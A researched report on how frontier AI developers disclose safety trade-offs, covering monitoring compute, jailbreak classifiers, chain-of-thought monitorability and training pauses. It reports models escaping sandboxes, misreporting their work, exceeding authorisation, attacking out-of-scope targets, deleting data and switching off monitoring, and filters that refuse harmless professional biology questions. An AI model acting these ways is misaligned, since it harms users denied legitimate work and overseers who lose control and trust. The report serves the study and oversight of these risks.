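# Disclosure of safety trade-offs by AI developers, and whether it can replace trust

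## What do AI developers trade off between capability, speed and safety?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and, when they run as "agents", carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The same abilities can help a malicious user attack a network or work towards a biological weapon. A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for, such as by accessing systems outside its task. Developers therefore lower the risk from their models with safeguards, such as filters, monitors, security controls and delays. Most safeguards require giving up some capability, speed or money. A developer makes a safety trade-off when it gives these up to lower risk, or accepts more risk to gain them.

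The forum post *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* argues informally that such trade-offs are hard to escape, because for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, another agent achieves more of it unsafely. The post gives no proof, and even if the claim holds for all conceivable agents, it doesn't show how much capability companies give up for safety in the systems they actually build. The commercial pressure from investors who want better models soon is easier to document. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at valuations of several trillion dollars, and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years.

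### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. In research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. In internal deployment, the company's employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, the company releases it.

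During training, developers give up mainly computing power and time for safety. A model first learns to predict very large amounts of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earns a reward. Many of these tasks involve running code, so a capable model can cause damage long before the developer announces it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of a sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to its stronger models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models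 for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI will not pass the 20% compute cost of its safety monitoring on to customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing power it monitors. Without that share, outsiders cannot convert the 20% into a sum of money or a number of lost experiments.

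Other choices at this stage concern the model's design. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this chain of thought is one of the better places to catch misbehaviour. Monitorability is how reliably an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions whether it is misbehaving. Some designs that need less computing power are less monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared models of different sizes at matched levels of capability. A small model that reasoned at length could do about as well as a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power per answer. With the same computing power, the large model could have reasoned for longer and been slightly more capable than the small one, but much less monitorable. OpenAI calls the difference a "monitorability tax". It trained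 each model only once and didn't measure waiting time, which a customer may care about more than computing power.

OpenAI researchers had used the phrase earlier, in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), for a different sacrifice. They tried training a model with rewards for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable. A small amount of this training produced models that were both more capable and better behaved. With too much, the models kept cheating at their tasks but no longer showed it in their written reasoning. The tax in that case is the improvement a developer forgoes by not training the chain of thought in this way.

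Developers can reduce the losses from such trade-offs. Shortening a model's reasoning, for example, can weaken its connection to what the model does. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded and recovered most or all of the lost monitorability with an additional round of training.

Developers that deploy a model internally must decide how soon to let staff use it and how often to interrupt them. Early access speeds up the company's own work, but it also puts a model that outsiders have not yet tried inside the company's systems. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. When the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within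 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and each false alarm interrupts someone's work.

When a developer releases a model before its safeguards are precise, users may have harmless questions turned away. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the company built a more precise filter. Anthropic chose to release early, even though this meant diverting harmless questions. By August it had a revised filter that cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests but still blocked professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

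*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" that Anthropic creates by deliberately setting its filters to trigger on requests it knows are probably benign. The margin is meant to let fewer dangerous requests through and to prevent a user who gets a little way around the filter from reaching anything harmful. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

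For another set of requests, those about developing frontier language models, Anthropic tried to avoid this drawback by using safeguards that users could not see. A visible filter takes time to build because it must withstand people probing it for weaknesses. An invisible one can be ready sooner and can be narrower, with few false positives. After an outcry, the company reversed itself within days. It called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might now see more false positives.

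The most drastic safeguard is not to release a model at all. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, because in tests it was less honest about its own actions and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. OpenAI may not have given up much usefulness. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as routine, since the model would not have been good for users. A coding agent that misreports its work is both less useful and riskier, so a developer needs no special concern for safety to withhold it.

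### The safety-usefulness model

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, offers a simple model of these decisions in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In it, a developer can deploy its AI in many ways, which vary in safety and usefulness. Some are wasteful because another option is at least as good on both counts and better on one. The remaining options form the efficient frontier, or Pareto frontier, along which more safety always means less usefulness. The developer's safety budget is how much usefulness it will give up for safety.

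Someone who wants more safety can then either improve the techniques, so that the same sacrifice yields more safety, or persuade the developer to sacrifice more. At the extreme, this can mean not training or not deploying a model at all. Shlegeris writes that he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies towards bigger sacrifices, and less on a few insiders who install measures that require little sacrifice.

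He offers several definitions of safety and usefulness. Safety can be the probability that the company's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned action, and usefulness the probability that other people cause no catastrophe. These definitions make sense for a developer that fears a reckless competitor. Usefulness can also be measured as speed, so that the burden of a safeguard might be equivalent to slowing everything the developer does by 20%.

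The model fits two situations well. In one, the developer shares the concerns of the person using the model but is in a race it cannot leave. In the other, the developer cares less but agrees to changes chosen by people such as its own employees, up to some limit on the total burden. Oddly, the first case implies that capability research can raise the safety budget, because a developer with a larger lead can give up more for safety. Shlegeris thinks this effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to competitors. The model fits badly where a company mainly wants to satisfy outsiders whose idea of safety differs from that of the person using the model.

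In an invented example, a developer is about to release a coding agent and expects 100 serious incidents a year if it adds no monitoring. It will run one of four monitoring systems that its engineers have designed. Each system needs extra computing power, measured as a percentage of what the agent itself uses.

| Option | Extra computing power | Incidents prevented | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|---|
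| A. Quick screen of all activity | 1% | 40 | 60 |
| B. Quick screen, then a strong monitor on whatever it flags | 5% | 70 | 30 |
| C. Older monitor on all activity | 12% | 65 | 35 |
| D. Strong monitor on all activity | 20% | 85 | 15 |

Option C is "dominated" by B, which uses less computing power and prevents more incidents, so no budget makes C the right choice. A, B and D form the frontier. With a budget of 3% of its agent's computing power the developer chooses A, with 10% it chooses B, and with 25% it chooses D. Each step along the frontier prevents fewer incidents per percentage point of computing power. Option A prevents 40 incidents for one point. Moving from A to B prevents 30 more for four points, or 7.5 per point, and moving from B to D prevents 15 more for fifteen points, or one per point. A developer can reasonably stop at B only if it thinks an incident does less harm than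 the loss of 1% of its agent's computing power.

Suppose the budget is 3%, so the company runs A and expects 60 incidents. It could reduce the expected number to 30 by running B, either because its engineers find a way to run B for 2% or because it raises the budget to 5%. An outsider who learns only that the company runs A cannot tell whether B was unavailable, over budget or never considered, and each would call for a different response.

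Real developers do not know their incident numbers this well. If later tests showed that C prevents 80 incidents, it would be back on the frontier.

### A real case: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published figures good enough to repeat the exercise for one family of safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about permitted and forbidden content, and had a model generate training examples from it. They then used the examples to train smaller models, called classifiers, to tell permitted content from forbidden content. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the main model's answer as the model produces it and can stop it midway.

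Anthropic's first prototype filter against jailbreaks was very hard to break, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. An improved version, with better training data, new thresholds and a classifier that needed less computing power, cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts in automated tests from 86% to under 5%. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations used to measure it, that increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and harmless chemistry questions were disproportionately affected. The 0.38-point increase is for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

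*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor to the 2025 design. The new system saves computation mainly by using a "probe", a small calculation on the activity already occurring inside the model as it writes. In one worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), against some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. The researchers compared four systems, including their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design, and paid outside testers to attack them.

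| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

On these measures, the two-stage system outperforms both systems above it in the table. The single classifier had improved robustness at 50% more computing power, but it became a poor choice once a design that needed less computing power existed. It still has one advantage that the table omits. Testers needed 100 hours to find the one attack that worked against it on every target question, whereas serious weaknesses in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average to find.

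The final system uses one-eighth of the computing power of the two-stage system but refuses slightly more traffic. It is hard to say whether it is also more robust, because testing found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, against five in 569,000 for the two-stage system, and chance could easily produce that gap. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final computing overhead of roughly 1%, down from a large overhead about a year earlier. Some protection is still lost, because the strong classifier in a system of this type sees only what the lighter screen flags, as *Exstill* (2026) points out.

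The size of a reported improvement also depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, when measured against the rebuilt 2025 design in its own researchers' table. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would think users gained more than a reader who saw only the second.

### When a trade-off counts as disclosed

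Disclosure is a company's release of information to the public, a regulator or an outside assessor. Much of it comes in a few standard documents. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report gives the evidence for and against a risk, but need not conclude that the system is safe enough. A company can publish hundreds of pages of these documents without disclosing the options it chose between.

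This report counts a trade-off as disclosed only if outsiders learn which option the developer chose, the main option it rejected, and what it gained and lost. OpenAI's 20% figure fails this test because the company disclosed what it lost, but not a level of monitoring it rejected or an estimate of the risk removed. Anthropic comes much closer in its account of the Fable 5 biology filter, where it plainly states the choice, the alternative and the reason. The account is weakest on the loss, since readers can't work out from an 85% improvement how many harmless questions the filter originally blocked.

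A disclosed statement can still be false, so disclosure differs from verification, which is a check by someone outside the company that the statement is true. One way to arrange that check is to use an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with access to the developer's internal systems and staff over a period of time. Trust means relying on a company's honesty, competence or future conduct without being able to check. For example, Anthropic measured the refusal rate of 0.05% on a month of its own customers' traffic, which outsiders do not have. Anyone who accepts the number trusts Anthropic to have counted properly and reported the result honestly. Anyone who also assumes that the filter will still be running next year at the same setting is trusting Anthropic's future conduct, which a measurement from last winter cannot establish.

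## How much do developers reveal about these choices?

Observers often criticize frontier developers for keeping their safety trade-offs secret. This criticism is only partly true of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the most disputed models of 2026. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it published extensive evidence that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors. But the public had learned from a leak two days earlier about a design choice that may have made Astra harder to monitor, and it is still unclear what OpenAI gained from that choice.

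### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of Astra. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, wrote that the technique makes models more efficient but also leaves some of their reasoning out of the written chain of thought.

A language model normally passes each token through a stack of processing blocks once before producing the next token. A model with recurrent depth, also called a "looped transformer", passes the token through some or all of the same blocks again before producing anything. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that anyone can download. It runs each token through all 22 of its blocks twice, so it does as much processing as a model with 44 blocks but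 stores only half as many.

Looping saves memory, but the second pass needs as much computing power as 22 extra blocks would. Looping therefore saves computing power only if it produces a better model for the same amount of computing. SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka cites, estimated that looping cut the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard by about 7% to 18%.

Recurrent depth worries safety researchers because someone monitoring a model's chain of thought can read only what the model writes. A model that has to write down intermediate steps to solve a hard problem leaves a record to check. Each extra pass through the blocks lets the model do more work between written tokens without producing any text. With enough loops, a model might solve hard problems while writing almost nothing of use to a monitor.

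Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* The outside investigation he had just led into the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn reported that several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

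OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. He neither confirmed nor denied the use of recurrent depth, and promised more details later. Kahn also reported that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

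Pachocki had himself asked for more openness on this subject in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent groups. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, that paper asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results.

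On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with previous models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long section on the subject, and the finding is also one of seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for people who will never open the full card. The company's president, Greg Brockman, was less forthcoming when he presented Astra as a first glimpse of artificial general intelligence. Gizmodo noted that he didn't mention the growing difficulty of understanding such systems.

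The card describes another safeguard. OpenAI had already been monitoring its own staff's use of Astra with tools, and it now extended this to customers' use "with significant compute cost", but gave no figure. It also promised not to accept a decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not define the limit. That omission may matter soon, because *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the chances "very high" that chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer be able to do its present job within a year.

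### Did recurrent depth cause the decline?

OpenAI's researchers have consistently attributed the decline to something other than the architecture. Tomek Korbak, who worked on alignment at the company, called it a by-product of models becoming more intelligent, according to Gizmodo, though he also wrote that he was "deeply worried" about losing the chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought. This statement covers only one of the things that affect monitorability.

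Raschka, who doesn't work for OpenAI, also doubts that looping explains the short reasoning. He thinks Astra probably uses looping in some form, but stresses that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it backtracks less and writes less. He compares two older OpenAI models. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach a similar standard, and he knows of no strong concern that Sol is that much harder to interpret. Greater capability could therefore explain short reasoning, but that doesn't make the reasoning easier to monitor, and looping may be part of why a model became more capable.

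The critics mostly reasoned from how the technique works. They could not compare Astra with a version without recurrent depth, since only OpenAI could train one.

OpenAI published better evidence on November 10 in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study on which Pachocki was a senior author. The researchers used two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the form and content of its reasoning when a user asks it to. Models reasoned better without writing when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought.

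These results support what OpenAI wrote in the system card about control, which the study linked to training. They fit less well with Pachocki's broader assurance in September. If some architectural changes help models reason without writing, architecture is one of the causes of the decline in monitorability, even if monitorability would have declined without those changes. Inc. Russia's report on the study also listed efforts to save computing power among the causes. That would make part of the decline a trade-off, in the strict sense, between money and monitorability.

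The critics have not proved their case either, because a finding that some architectural changes matter does not establish that Astra's did, or by how much. The researchers call both measures imperfect, and Inc. Russia reported that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors. On present evidence, recurrent depth may have made Astra somewhat harder to monitor, but greater capability and changes in training would probably have made monitoring harder anyway.

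OpenAI could settle more of this question without publishing the design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a model could do without writing it down. The measure accompanies a proposal that AI companies share information about how far their architectures allow such reasoning. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is a rough disclosure of this kind, but OpenAI left the architecture out of its GPT-4 technical report, so outsiders cannot turn "within a factor of two" into a number. A factor of two would also fit both a model that runs its blocks twice and an ordinary one with twice as many blocks.

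### Applying the three-part test to Astra

The Astra case involves at least three decisions. OpenAI was much more open about some than about others, judging by whether outsiders learned what it chose, what option it rejected, and what the gains and losses were.

OpenAI disclosed very little about the model's design. Outsiders know of its recurrent depth from a leak and informal replies to it. The remark that OpenAI limited looping to keep reasoning legible comes closest to disclosing a rejected option, since it implies that the company could have used more. OpenAI would deserve credit if it gave up a cheaper or more capable model for this reason. But without an estimate of what more looping would have saved, outsiders can't tell whether the company made a large sacrifice or rejected an option it hardly wanted.

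OpenAI was far more open about its decision to release Astra despite the decline. It stated the main drawback prominently and explained that it went ahead because Astra seemed better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or switching off monitoring, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

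OpenAI also published reasons to distrust this comparison. In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra could have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This reduces the concern but cannot rule out awareness that a model never writes down, and unwritten reasoning had become harder to monitor. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to expand on these limitations.

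The card also includes results that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

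OpenAI's disclosure about the release is weakest on the option it rejected, which was to delay Astra until it had restored some of the lost monitorability. The card doesn't estimate how long that would have taken, though OpenAI may not have been keeping an estimate secret. At the time of the release, it was still investigating why Astra had gained so much control over its chain of thought and whether it could reverse this in future training, so it could hardly have given a reliable estimate of how long a fix would take.

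That excuse does not apply to the monitoring of customers. OpenAI knew roughly how much computing power it was setting aside, and two weeks earlier it had published an estimate of 20% for the overhead of its internal monitoring. Readers can't assume the same figure applies to customers, because OpenAI wrote that the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work. If OpenAI had published a similar estimate for customers' use instead of calling the amount "significant", outsiders could have compared it with other developers' figures.

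### The 2023 pledge of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike, to solve the problem within four years.

The words "to date" limited the commitment to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which it could use over four years. Many people understood it as a fifth of everything the company had. The difference is large for a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be only 2% of the new total.

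It was also unclear which teams would get the computing power. The announcement described the new team, Superalignment, as OpenAI's main bet but added that many teams would contribute. But outsiders, and apparently many people inside the company, thought the computing power was for Superalignment. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

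That summer, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period", and had always meant this for safety work across the company. OpenAI left out the four-year deadline. It also replaced the control of superhuman AI with "AI safety", which is broad enough to include filters for today's products.

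OpenAI may still keep the pledge as it now interprets it, since the original four years run until July 2027. But when it replied, it had not published the total computing power in question, what work counted, or how much it had already used. Without this information, neither outsiders nor OpenAI can show whether the company has kept its promise. The clearest evidence came from former staff and anonymous sources, and it concerned one team's share of the resources.

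### Pauses and a cancelled release

Developers can disclose the time they give up for safety more easily than the computing power. When a company pauses training, the alternative was clearly to continue, and anyone can use the dates to measure at least part of the lost time. OpenAI has a fairly good record of disclosing such delays, though it often did so after the fact.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had missed. Publishing this was awkward because it was evidence that those tests were inadequate. OpenAI used the failures to design new tests.

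The fastest disclosure concerned Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The next day, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also announced it would slow Astra's development and pause any internal activity that didn't meet stricter security rules.

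OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning became public on August 18. The company described it in the past tense, so it had probably begun by August 4. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. In September OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged that breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had described the breach by the end of October, and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* gave the dates of the pause.

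| Decision by OpenAI in 2026 | Date of the decision | Date of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Astra as possibly "Critical" for cyberattacks | August 6 | August 7 |
| Pause reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks | Probably by August 4 | August 18 |
| Keep the largest planned training run on hold | Unclear, but still in force on August 18 | August 18 |
| Pause training and evaluation of the most capable models | September 20 (until October 1) | November at the latest |
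| Drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Autumn, exact date unclear | Autumn |

The one-day delay concerned a product that OpenAI was about to launch and would have had to explain anyway. Both completed pauses affected work inside the company, and outsiders seem to have learned of them only after they ended. Five decisions are too few to prove a pattern, but a regulator or competitor who wanted to respond during a pause would have learned of it too late.

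OpenAI's explanations were also less clear than its dates. In its August 18 statement, the company said the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible cyber capabilities had made its safety work more urgent. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune added that OpenAI's safety framework had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the slowdown was voluntary and how much OpenAI's own rules required.

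Revealing a pause can help a company's reputation as well as embarrass it. OpenAI presented this pause as proof that it was "pacing model development", a phrase the whole industry had begun to use. A developer can expect some praise for pausing, but less for publishing what a safeguard costs each month or naming a safer design it rejected.

Anthropic, by contrast, said at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If so, Anthropic avoided the delay by investing in safety earlier. But a developer that had accepted more risk could have said the same thing, and outsiders would have needed comparable incident records from both companies to judge Anthropic's claim.

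The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra does better on the three-part test than most, since the rejected option is obvious and OpenAI gave its reasons. Outsiders know less about how much the company gave up, which depends on how much better the model was than GPT-6 Astra in other respects.

### Late and missing system cards

Developers generally publish a system card with a new model, and Astra's appeared on the day of its release. For some earlier models, developers published the card late or not at all. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said the model scored no higher than "Medium" in any risk category. OpenAI had promised in its safety framework at the time to publish a scorecard with the level in each category, but the scorecard it added about two months later gave only the overall level. It published the full system card, with the results by category, in August, nearly three months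 after the release.

The eventual card was informative and supported the original assurance, but the delay mattered. Press reports that summer claimed that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet its launch date, which would have been an ordinary trade-off between speed and safety. The card might have helped outsiders assess that claim, but it did not yet exist.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. That reason is defensible, and OpenAI at least gave it, but it leaves the developer to decide which of its models count as frontier models.

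The case of o3-pro, from June 2025, is harder to classify. This was OpenAI's o3 model with more computing power for each answer, and it had no card of its own. More computing power can make a model more capable, including at dangerous tasks, so o3's safety results did not necessarily apply to o3-pro. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, could see why the company might have skipped a full assessment, because the results might have been much the same and staff had other launches to prepare. He argued that OpenAI should have said so if that was the reason. One sentence would have disclosed the option chosen, the option rejected and the time saved.

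The Astra card comes close to this standard in one place. It reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version and could read its chain of thought on two of them. It also includes Apollo's view that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the time was so short. Readers can see that the schedule weakened the evidence, but not how much longer Apollo would have needed or what OpenAI would have given up by allowing more time.

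### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Most of these cases come from OpenAI, which made many such decisions public in 2026. The best source for comparing companies is an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

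The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Only seven agreed, half as many as the year before. The team compiled reports from public material for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, and left out the remaining ten. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of effort in responding to the index or a wish to keep secrets.

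The average score was 40.69 out of 100, and the companies fell into three groups.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, and none of them is a leading frontier developer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a humiliating rank but have little to gain from a high one. Anthropic, which did not submit a report, received points on almost every item where OpenAI did, and on others as well.

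The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the drop as a decline in openness. Part of the drop comes from a harder test. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, tightened several others and left only nine unchanged. They also added companies that had never taken part. Some of the decline is real, because some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The index cannot show how much of the fall comes from such reversals.

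The index's page still lists the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and articles from 2026 that mention a fall from 58 to 40 are repeating its result. The edition covers models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so its scores predate the Astra card and everything else OpenAI disclosed in the summer and autumn of 2026.

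None of the 100 indicators measures whether a company discloses which safer or riskier option it rejected, but several cover part of that information. One gives a point for a detailed description of the model's architecture, which would have included recurrent depth. Another covers whether the developer has measured how well its safeguards work, and so what it gained from them. A company could earn all 100 points and outsiders might still be unable to tell whether it had considered anything safer than what it built.

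The indicator closest to a safety trade-off is "internal compute allocation", which covers how a company divides its computing power among the teams that build a model and prepare it for release. Clear disclosure of this by OpenAI would have resolved much of the confusion about its 2023 pledge. The indicator is in the resources group, where OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 out of 34 points.

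## Should these choices be public, and what speaks for keeping them private?

A low score on the transparency index is a fault only if someone outside the company has a good use for the missing information. Rival developers, scientists, governments and people who could be hurt when a safeguard fails have different uses for it, so a disclosure that helps one group may do nothing for the others.

### Who has a use for the information?

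The victims of an AI accident may never have used the model that caused it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, contrasts AI with driving. Drivers can lower much of their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but people cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely. If a company's choice of a cheaper safeguard puts strangers at risk, they have a claim to know about it, even if they can do little with the knowledge.

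Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argue in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) that people have a basic democratic right to know what goals and principles developers train powerful AI systems to follow. That right doesn't obviously extend to knowing how much computing power a developer uses for monitoring. The argument from risk is broader, because it covers any decision that shifts danger onto other people.

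Disclosure also gives people time to prepare. Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives the example of a model that can explain new ways to make biological weapons. Biosecurity experts and officials could strengthen other defences if they learned of this immediately.

A developer can learn from a rival's safeguards if the rival describes them well enough to copy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists this among three benefits of publishing evidence about risk in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Companies find it socially and legally hard to share detailed information with competitors in private, so their researchers read each other's papers, system cards and risk reports. Cotra often talks to these readers and thinks the documents rarely contain enough practical detail to be as useful as they could be. Anthropic's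 papers on jailbreak filters contain more of this detail than most. A competitor could use them to build a similar two-stage filter and test whether it saves as much computing power. OpenAI's remark that monitoring customers takes "significant" compute gives a competitor nothing to copy or test.

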